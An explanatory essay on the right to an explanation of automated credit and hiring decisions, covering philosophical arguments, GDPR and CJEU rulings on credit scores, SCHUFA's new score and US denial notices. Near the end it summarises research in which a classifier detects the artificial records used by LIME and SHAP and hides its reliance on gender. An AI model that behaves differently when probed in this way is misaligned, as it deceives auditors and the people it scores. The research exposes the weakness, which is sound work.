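Taylor asks what an explanation would have to contain to serve these purposes. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. She learns what to change, but not whether the lender treats loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely of wealth, which would arguably be less fair. So she may need to know why a factor counts as well as which factor it was.

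Taylor doubts that such reasons are available. It may be impossible to identify even the factors that determined a complex model's decision, and software has no motives to report. Demanding reasons would also mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers or actuaries. Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it happens.

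The point about motives seems weak. A bank has reasons for using loan history even if its software has none. Banks often keep these reasons secret, but a law could require disclosure. Taylor's objection is stronger when a model has found a pattern that nobody chose. But outcomes mostly show what happens to groups, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well they could protect individual autonomy.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or less effective than some alternative at achieving its aims. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Aisha's case gives their view some support, because a copy of her file would expose the error without any explanation of the model. How often only an explanation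 would reveal the error is an empirical question, and institutions have little incentive to count such cases.

Another objection, which Huang and Grote attribute to Grote and Paulo (2025), is that interpreting these explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which one can't expect of lay people. Grote and Paulo favour a model borrowed from medicine, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Vredenburgh's free experts would meet this objection, but they would need funding.

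Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations can reduce accuracy. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and open to independent checking. It can easily meet both requirements if the criteria are fixed in advance, like an income limit for a benefit. But Cordasco and Véliz think these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go, which is plausibly true of much hiring. Requiring detailed explanations everywhere would therefore make decisions worse, so they conclude that self-advocacy can't ground a general right to explanation. They accept that institutions sometimes owe such explanations for reasons of legality, fairness and trust.

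### Are people any easier to explain?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque software may be applying a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. A hiring committee explains its choice by citing its members' beliefs about the candidates and their aim of finding the right one, and nobody expects an account of what happened in their brains. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) takes up this example and concludes that an equal standard for AI would require only limited access to a system's workings.

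This is a good reason not to demand an account of every number inside a neural network, but it doesn't justify giving no explanation at all, because a committee that refused to say anything about its choice would fall short of the same standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* also argues that an opaque procedure can threaten people's autonomy even if it does its job excellently, whether software or a person carries it out. Vredenburgh likewise applies her right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so neither argument depends on holding algorithms to a different standard from people.

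According to Taylor, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. One reason to ask more of software is scale, since a flaw in a widely used model can harm everyone it scores, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only her own applicants. Software can also meet the demand more easily, because people can rerun it with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes.

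### Three purposes

Some of these disputes arise because people want explanations for different purposes. Huang and Grote distinguish three:

| Purpose | What is in question | What would help | Who has to supply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justifying the model's use | The model, for everyone it will judge | Its track record, and evidence that its goals and factors are legitimate | Developers and the institution |
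| Recourse | A future decision about one person | Changes she could make that would lead to approval | The institution |
| Contesting | A past decision about one person | Signs of an error or a forbidden factor in her case | The affected person, using what the institution tells her |

An institution's justification for using a system depends on the system's track record because the institution is choosing a policy for a whole population. A good record isn't a complete justification, though, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. For example, a system that predicts health costs very well may be a poor guide to who needs care.

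A track record can't serve the other two purposes, recourse and contesting, because it is the same for every applicant. Someone seeking recourse assumes the refusal was sound and wants advice, whereas someone contesting it suspects it was wrong, and the institution may face liability if she can show that. Huang and Grote therefore set a modest standard, under which she needs enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, but not necessarily enough to win it.

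They also assume the decision is fully automated. If an official makes the decision with the software's help, the affected person also needs to know how the official used the output.

### What a counterfactual can miss

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. The usual way to find one is to search for a small change in the input that reverses the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using these explanations to inform people without disclosing a model's internal logic. They held at the time that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, a question European courts have since taken up in cases about credit scores.

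Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. A model that rejects Kenji for a job might have accepted him if he had another year's experience, and also if he were white. An employer that reports only the experience has told him the truth but concealed the discrimination. Huang and Grote think that Kenji should be able to rely on either statement, even if the extra experience was the smaller change.

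Checking a model for every forbidden factor is hard because changing one factor at a time can miss their combined effect. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to reverse, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

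In other cases the right counterfactual is available, but the person can't tell what it means. Huang and Grote imagine a patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Telling him that he would have been rated low-risk if he weren't vegan helps him spot the mistake only if he knows all this.

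Errors in the data are different again, because the affected person may know the truth perfectly well and never learn that it matters. Suppose Aisha earns £4,000 a month and pays £1,200 a month on existing debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 30%. The bank's file still lists a car loan that she has paid off, at £800 a month, which raises the ratio to 50%. She wants to buy a £250,000 flat with a 10% deposit. The bank approves an application if

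debt-to-income ratio − deposit ≤ 30 percentage points

Using the figures in the file, the result is 50 − 10 = 40, so the bank refuses. Using the correct figures, it is 30 − 10 = 20, and she qualifies easily.

The bank tells Aisha that it would have approved her with a 20% deposit. This is true, because 50 − 20 = 30. It could also have truthfully said that it would have approved her if she earned £5,000 a month. Neither statement mentions the car loan. Aisha may spend years saving another £25,000 for a mortgage she already qualified for, and when the bank finally approves her, its advice will seem to have been good.

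The bank could instead have told her that it would have accepted a ratio of 40% or less. She knows hers is 30%, so she would have noticed the error. All these statements are faithful to the model, so the bank couldn't use a test of faithfulness to choose which to send. Huang and Grote note that such errors tend to be random, so no rule for choosing a single counterfactual will reliably pick one that reveals the error, whereas showing her the file would reveal it.

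### Asking more than once

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let affected people test several counterfactuals of their own on the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a higher personality score, and then with a different race. The institution would no longer control which explanation he saw. In the loan example, Aisha could enter her true debts of £1,200 and see the refusal turn into an approval. This would reveal the error, but only if she thought to ask about her debts.

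If people could ask unlimited questions, they could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit, even though each extra question improves the chance of finding an error. Someone with 20 questions can't work through 1,023 combinations, so she has to guess which ones are worth asking about. She may not know which facts about herself are relevant, just as a patient with a headache may know all her own habits but not which of them matters.

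For this reason Huang and Grote would add a model card (a short document about the model's design and performance) that lists the features that usually matter most, and caseworkers who know the law, the field and earlier cases. This support is expensive, and people who are already privileged may be best able to use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote present the scheme as one option and leave open how much cost is tolerable. They think counterfactuals are unlikely to be enough for contesting decisions without some support of this kind.

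### What remains in dispute

When we separate these purposes, the two grounds for accepting a decision conflict less than they seemed to. The bank's evidence that the software is accurate may justify using it, but the bank may still owe Aisha a way to find the mistake in her file.

The conflict returns if explanations make a system less accurate. Suppose an opaque system makes 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 and a readable one makes 600. If explanations help people get more than 100 of the 600 corrected, the readable system leaves fewer people with a wrong decision. This ignores errors that people could get corrected without explanations, and correct decisions that a challenge might overturn. So far, the two sides could settle their disagreement by counting the wrong decisions left uncorrected under each system.

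If people get only 20 decisions corrected, the readable system leaves 580 wrong decisions, while the opaque one leaves 500. A defender of track records will choose the opaque system. Someone who shares Vredenburgh's view might still choose the readable one, because all 10,000 people can plan around its rules and object to them. They would then disagree about whether that is worth 80 more wrong decisions, which measuring accuracy can't settle.

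## Credit scores in Austria and Germany

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so it was hard to see why the check had gone against her.

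CK complained, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company had not told her enough about how it reached its assessment, or given adequate reasons for withholding the information. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, thought the company had already done enough. CK still had no explanation she could use, so she went to court again. The Vienna administrative court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, what the company had to tell her.

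### What the GDPR provides

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation what it does with data about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) requires it to disclose this and supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for the person.

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or they explicitly consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

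Recital 71 of the GDPR, which the CJEU quotes in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among its safeguards. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. Under the same recital, organisations should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, so it covers both explanation and reliability as grounds for accepting an algorithmic decision. Recitals are part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

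In 2017 this led to a dispute about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation at all. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They thought the binding articles required at most an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. Legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but had left it in the recital, which looked deliberate. The words "envisaged consequences" in Article 15 also seemed to refer to future effects, which an organisation could describe before it had decided anything about anyone.

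Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it and helps her use her other rights. She can hardly contest a decision if she knows only how the system treats people in general. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were so different. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands how it works and knows the input can determine why it produced a particular output.

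That last argument is convincing for a table of points and less so for a large model, where a person might understand the general design and still not know what decided her own case. But the argument from purpose doesn't depend on it. It also seems stronger than the argument from drafting history, because a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who can't find out what she is contesting.

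### Who has to explain a score

The dispute didn't matter much to people with bad credit scores as long as nobody had to explain the scores. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) compares their position to ping-pong. The bank referred them to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank made the decision. The bank usually couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

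The case that changed this (C-634/21) concerned a German woman who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which has the information.

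This closed one gap, but a borrower now had to show that the lender had drawn strongly on the score, and only the lender knew whether it had. Lenders could also say that they had considered other factors.

### What the Court requires

The CJEU answered the Vienna court on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22). Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer is "entitled to an explanation". The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

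An agency can't meet this duty by handing over the algorithm, because the Court did not consider an algorithm a concise and intelligible explanation. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds, in its headnotes, that a full description of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still fail to reveal the error, as Aisha's case showed.

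The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles in the 2017 dispute. The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15 itself, read in light of what the person needs to use Article 22. It required an explanation of the principles applied to her rather than just a general description of the system.

Agencies had often responded to requests for explanations by citing trade secrets. The Court held that if an agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow national law to exclude access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

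Under a 2014 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, described in slides by Blasek (2025), trade secrecy protected the score formula, the weight of each element and the composition of the comparison groups. A credit agency could refuse to discuss any of them, but now it has to persuade someone who has seen the material that secrecy is justified.

### What CK could check

After consulting an expert, the Vienna court had a fairly exact idea of what CK should receive. The Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch lists four items. The court also considered a fifth, a list of the scores Dun & Bradstreet had given other people under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

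| Disclosure | What CK could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The data behind each factor | Find facts that are wrong, out of date or about somebody else |
| The mathematical formula | Recalculate her score and see how the factors combine |
| Her own value on each factor | See which factors pulled the score down |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | Check that the agency put her in the right band, and see how near she was to the next one |
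| Other people's scores under the same rule | Check that the agency really used this formula, and used it on everyone |

Suppose the agency gives 10 points for having lived at an address for less than two years and 25 for two years or more. CK moved 26 months ago but received 10 points. The agency might have the correct moving date and the correct formula, but it has put her in the wrong interval. To notice the error, she needs to know both her points and the intervals.

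This is more than the CJEU required, since it didn't think that a formula was a good explanation or that an agency had to describe every step. The Court is surely right about most customers, but less clearly right about CK. She had already received information that seemed to contradict the refusal, so she needed a way to test whether the company was telling her the truth. A plain-language paragraph is easier to read than a formula, but its errors are harder to detect. A court or authority can inspect the material on her behalf, but only if the dispute reaches them.

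The ruling does not oblige Dun & Bradstreet to show customers that its scores are accurate. The Court discussed only the accuracy of CK's data and of what the company told her. An agency could fully meet the duty by truthfully explaining a score that predicts nothing. If it gave people points for the last digit of their phone number, it would have to say so, and the customer could use that explanation to object. But a factor that sounds sensible could be just as useless, and the information in the first four rows of the table would not reveal this.

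The fifth row comes closest to a track record. If the list also showed which of these people had later paid their bills, CK could see whether people with her score usually paid. Without that information, she could learn only that the company applied the same rule to everyone, and the rule might be a bad one.

Recital 71 does ask for appropriate statistical procedures, and German law has been more definite. According to Blasek, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act calls for scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical methods, and SCHUFA answers with independent outside experts and disclosure to the supervisory authority. This resembles the certification that Schmidt and Blatt propose, and the customer doesn't see the evidence. (The CJEU itself has paid more attention to error rates elsewhere, in a case about the screening of air passengers.)

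### The national courts disagree

After the CJEU's 2023 ruling, the SCHUFA case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden that had referred it. In November 2025 that court held that SCHUFA owed the claimant a proper explanation of her score. The record showed that she had been refused a loan, so the court did not have to speculate about what harm the score might have done. Most people who ask about their scores are in a weaker position because they have no such refusal to point to.

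The Bamberg higher regional court (OLG Bamberg) took a narrow view of the rights of people who are scored in its January 2026 order, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). It accepted claims under Article 22 only where the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without anyone else exercising judgement in between. Creating a score or passing it on was not enough. On this reading, a bank could protect the credit agency from such claims simply by having an employee consider the application.

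Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, was stricter about the facts than about the legal principles in a case it decided in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he first asked the credit agency for information in April 2021. The lower court found that such companies could automatically refuse to let a customer with a bad score pay by instalments or on account, and it considered this enough to entitle him to information. The agency objected that he was entitled to nothing if a decision might merely have happened "somehow, somewhere, sometime".

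The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed. Following its own rulings of December 2025 and of January and May 2026, it held that the mere possibility of harm does not trigger the right to an explanation. The right requires a concrete decision about the person that relied heavily on the score and affected them significantly. The lower court had made no findings on whether the mail-order company had refused the man anything, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set its judgment aside. This left unresolved, more than five years after his first request, whether he had a right to an answer.

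The strict reading has decent support in the text, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions in Article 22, and those decisions have to affect someone. But Article 15(1)(h) also says "at least in those cases", which leaves room for explanations in other cases. The strict reading also creates a problem for the man, because he may need an explanation to discover that the score harmed him.

### The German judgment of October 2026

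Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard four SCHUFA cases on 18 June 2026 and gave judgment on 21 October. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them (I ZR 227/25) in detail.

In October 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimant a table of every score it had given to companies about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave a rating, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and a mark between "++" and "––" for types of data such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. But when the same bank asked about him several times, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why.

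The tenfold difference might have arisen, for example, because his file changed between the enquiries, somebody entered a debt wrongly, or the bank asked about different products. A correct table of scores did not let him work out which of these had happened.

The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced the score, and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly its informative or predictive value. The Federal Court of Justice overturned this and sent all four cases back. Its reasoning is more favourable to borrowers than the reactions to the ruling suggest. SCHUFA celebrated, and *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported the outcome as a win for the data collectors.

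The court accepted that calculating a score is a decision, and that SCHUFA makes it automatically, but there was no finding that the score had significantly affected the claimant. As in Austria, he must have suffered an actual disadvantage. SCHUFA says it calculates his "base score" only for his own information and never passes it on. If that is true, he has no right to an explanation of that score, even though it is the one he is most likely to see.

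The German court then made the disadvantage much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company or one of its affiliates made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. The judges reasoned that the right would otherwise be worthless in practice, because three parties are involved and none of them has all the information. This departed from the stricter approach of six higher regional courts. The judges were also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, since that duty doesn't show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

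Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". The court assumes a connection if the thunder follows the lightning closely enough. The rule might not have helped the Austrian claimant, who still had to point to a refusal. But a person with a rejection letter and a dated list of enquiries should now be able to get past the first obstacle without seeing the bank's internal files.

If the right exists, SCHUFA's 2023 letters were not good enough. Pfitzer reports that the agency would have to explain which criteria it uses to calculate its scores and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles such as the gap between 2.13% and 22.43%. A general appeal to trade secrecy would not excuse it. The Dresden court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be, and the claimants may reword the requests that the judges found too vague.

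The Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a score's accuracy (*Aussagekraft*), because information about a model's scientific soundness goes beyond the right of access. The CJEU had left this question to inference, and this ruling is the clearest answer yet. The claimant may be able to learn why SCHUFA gave him 22.43%, but he can't use the GDPR to learn whether about 22 in 100 people with that score actually pay.

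German law might fill the gap. Blasek discusses a 2024 draft of a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act that did include the word *Aussagekraft*. A section 37a on scoring came into force on 20 November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv expects it to strengthen the rules on transparency and on the data that agencies may use, though people will still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

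Hubrig's main objection is that people can find out how their score was calculated only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to somebody else. A right that was meant to give them control over their data then just helps them limit the damage. This objection seems fair, because the judgment helps people contest a past decision but does little to help them plan. Someone who wants to put her file in order before she applies for a mortgage gets nothing from it. US lenders also usually give their reasons when they refuse a loan, while German borrowers have to ask for them, possibly in court.

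### A score people can add up

By the time of the judgment, SCHUFA had started to replace the disputed score. It introduced a new one on 17 March 2026. In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas considers this one of the most significant changes to German credit scoring in recent years. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany.

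The old system gave one person several scores. In an example of Blasek's, a person has a base score of 99.62% and separate scores of 9,955 for banks, 9,947 for cooperative banks and 9,988 for mail order. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and uses 12 published criteria. People get points on each criterion and can add them up.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The criteria named here are real, but the points are invented to show the method:

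| Criterion | What the file shows | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of current address | 1 year | 35 |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card | 40 |
| Recent enquiries by companies | 3 | 50 |
| The other nine criteria together | | 530 |
| Total | | 655 |

Suppose this person has actually lived at her address for eight years, which would be worth 80 points. She can see that the entry is wrong and work out that correcting it would raise her score by 45 points to 700. If a lender requires 680, the error kept her from getting the loan. She needs no post-hoc explanation, because the table is the model. She also doesn't have to prove first that she was refused.

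Lenders set their own thresholds, so she may still not know that the threshold in her case was 680. She also can't tell from the table how many people with 655 points fail to pay.

### Did the new score work better?

SCHUFA replaced an opaque score with a readable one for almost all of Germany, which is probably about as close to a natural experiment as credit scoring will offer. However, the agency changed the scoring rule and the amount of disclosure together, so either could explain an increase in complaints. People may also complain more because they can see their scores more easily.

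Publishing the points doesn't show which score is more accurate. Testing that would require calculating both scores for the same people and seeing who pays. The new score has been in use for less than nine months, so lenders can't yet have a full year of results from it. SCHUFA could avoid the wait by calculating both scores from old files. Both scores are also in use for now, because companies are switching to the new one gradually.

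Borrowers as a group could be better off even if the new score proved slightly less accurate, as long as the published points helped enough of them get a false entry corrected and a refusal reversed. Even that comparison would rest partly on estimates for the people lenders refused.

The evidence so far is about complaints. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) draws on cases that German consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Advisers write up cases because they are striking, and the federation warns that the cases don't show how common the problems are. No comparable collection exists for the old score. The report can therefore show what kinds of trouble people had with a transparent score, but not whether they had more or less than before.

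Many complained that their score had fallen although neither their finances nor their behaviour had changed. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts had a score of 695 and felt it harmed him. Another said the old system had upgraded him just a day before the new one sharply lowered his score.

The score of 695 may be wrong about the man with €300,000 in savings, but it could still accurately summarize how people with similar entries behave if his savings aren't among the entries. His problem is the choice of reference class, because the 12 criteria can't identify the group he belongs to.

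Several people also said they couldn't tell which factors had caused the change, which is surprising for a score that anyone can add up. This is probably because the new table explains only the new score, and people would also need the old weights to understand why their score changed. When people asked SCHUFA, some received only general remarks about the method, and at least one got no reply.

Other complaints are possible only when the rule is published. People objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper provider or moving house, and to gaining them for having had a credit card for many years. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. A 22-year-old thought SCHUFA was treating the ordinary facts of being young as risks.

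These people know which factor counted against them and want to know why it should, as Taylor expected. The best answer would be evidence that people who have just moved default more often, other things being equal. Transparency here leads to a demand for a track record, which is why vzbv asks how anyone will ensure the quality and validity of the data and models.

Visible rules can also be a burden. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to keep a contract or an account to protect their score. They can now plan around the rules, in Vredenburgh's terms, but doing so may mean paying more for electricity. If enough people do this, the score may become less informative, because staying with a provider would no longer indicate much about who pays their bills.

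In one minor but instructive case, a man noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of registration, which he would have had to pay for, and it didn't tell him where the wrong entry had come from. The error was much like Aisha's, and with an opaque score he might never have known that his address mattered, but finding the error was not enough to get it corrected.

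### The AI Act and the future of Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

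Article 86 would help in some cases where the GDPR is weak. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so an official's involvement would not defeat the claim. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, so a borrower could ask the bank what part the score played, which the German court had to presume. However, Article 86 applies only to AI systems, and only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It isn't obvious that SCHUFA's new score, a readable table of 12 criteria, is an AI system, and the old score might be more likely to qualify.

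The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions they give to organisations that use the systems. A bank may therefore learn how accurate a system is, but Article 86 does not give the borrower a corresponding right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the amendments that led to the 2026 amending regulation. The proposal delayed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It did not expressly postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is in Chapter III. Under the proposal's wording, borrowers could therefore have gained a right to an explanation of high-risk systems in August 2026, before any system was classed as high-risk.

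The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Another proposed change to the GDPR would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Agencies might try to use this against someone like CK, whose real interest was in a phone contract.

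## Credit denial notices in the United States

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Unlike the German and Austrian claimants, she doesn't have to show that a score harmed her before she can learn about it. The lender's duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the detailed rules under the act. Congress passed ECOA in 1974, when lenders still often refused women credit unless a man co-signed, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A Senate committee expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also hoped that refused applicants would learn what to improve and get mistakes corrected.

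### What the notice must contain

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B, as reproduced by BankersOnline, requires the lender's reasons for a denial to be specific. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the notice has to mention it, even if she can't see what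 the car has to do with repaying a loan.

But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also doesn't have to disclose the points, which SCHUFA now does, or any evidence that the factor predicts default. Vredenburgh's borrower wants to know why a rule is appropriate, but she would learn only which factor the rule concerned.

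The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also lets applicants check the credit report behind a denial. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries). The applicant may therefore receive one list of reasons for her score and another for the refusal, and the lender can't substitute the first for the second.

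The Federal Reserve Board and FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* quotes a Senate committee that called the adverse action notice the FCRA's "primary tool" for discovering mistakes in credit reports. For example, if a US lender refused Aisha because of her debt-to-income ratio, it would have to name the ratio, and her credit report would probably still list the car loan she had paid off. She would have a good chance of finding the error by using both documents, since the notice wouldn't include the lender's figure of 50% and the report wouldn't show that the car loan mattered. If the lender had instead mistyped her salary, the credit report wouldn't help, and the FCRA wouldn't entitle her to a copy of the lender's own file.

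Regulation B requires much less evidence that a score works. The main exception is for scoring systems that use age, which lenders must build from data on past applicants, validate by accepted statistical methods and revalidate periodically.

### Two main reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender's score adds up points for card use, length of credit history and recent enquiries, and applicants need 80 points to pass. One applicant gets 60. To find the main reason for refusing her, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The commentary also allows it to use the average for all applicants.

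| | Card use | Credit history | Recent enquiries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Barely approved applicants, average | 32 | 34 | 16 | 82 |
| Her gap | 12 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| All applicants, average | 35 | 50 | 14 | 99 |
| Her gap | 15 | 20 | 4 | 39 |

In this example, the main reason for the denial is the applicant's card use if the lender compares her with barely approved applicants, and her credit history if it compares her with all applicants. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results to one of them. The lender here can therefore choose either as the main reason to give her, and both are accurate.

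When a lender considers 30 factors but has room for only four reasons in a denial notice, the choice of comparison group can determine whether the applicant learns about a particular factor at all. A lender that considers only three factors could avoid this problem by listing all of them.

The comparison with barely approved applicants seems more useful for someone who wants to apply again, because it shows how she differs from people who passed. But it is a poor guide to how much she should change. Raising her points for card use to their average would bring her total to 72. If she also matched them on recent enquiries, she would have 78, and the lender would still refuse her.

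### When there are no points to compare

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender can't see directly how much each one lowered the applicant's score. The lender may then use a post-hoc method, a separate calculation that estimates each factor's contribution. Many such methods use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

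Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 700. It subtracts 60 points if an applicant has missed a card payment, a loan payment, or both, and 20 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 620.

The Shapley value calculation starts with the typical applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, measuring how much the score falls at each step. The order matters because whichever missed payment comes first accounts for all 60 points and the other for none, so the calculation averages the results over every possible order. Each missed payment gets 30 points and the short history gets 20, which adds up to the full difference of 80.

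A simpler method is to put right one fact at a time and see how much the score improves:

| | Missed card payment | Missed loan payment | Short credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | −30 | −30 | −20 |
| Gain from changing only this fact | 0 | 0 | +20 |

Shapley values rank the missed payments first, but the simpler method ranks the short history first, because removing one missed payment doesn't help if the other remains. Both calculations are correct but measure different things. Methods often disagree like this in practice. In interviews by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had encountered such disagreements.

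Shapley values also depend on the choice of comparison group. In a simple points table, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points for that factor and the comparison group's average. The two calculations in the commentary are therefore Shapley values for two different comparison groups. A lender with a complex model must also choose a comparison group, and the applicant is even less likely to notice that choice.

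### Choosing a convenient explanation

With a thousand variables, nobody can go through every order, so software estimates the values from a sample. SHAP, a popular program for this, scores artificial applicants who combine one person's details with another's. Some of these applicants could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. LIME, another common tool, creates artificial applicants by altering the real applicant's details, then fits a simple model to their scores.

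Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They built a classifier that could tell real records from artificial ones. It used gender alone to decide on real records from a German credit dataset, but switched to a harmless factor when it detected an artificial record. LIME then tended to identify the harmless factor as the reason for decisions that really depended on gender. The method worked less well on SHAP.

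Most lenders who wanted a convenient explanation could get one by choosing how it is produced. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that whoever provides the explanation chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data, and that there is usually no agreed right answer to prove the choice wrong. They think such methods can help developers examine their own model, but not when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests.

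I would put refused applicants in the second situation.

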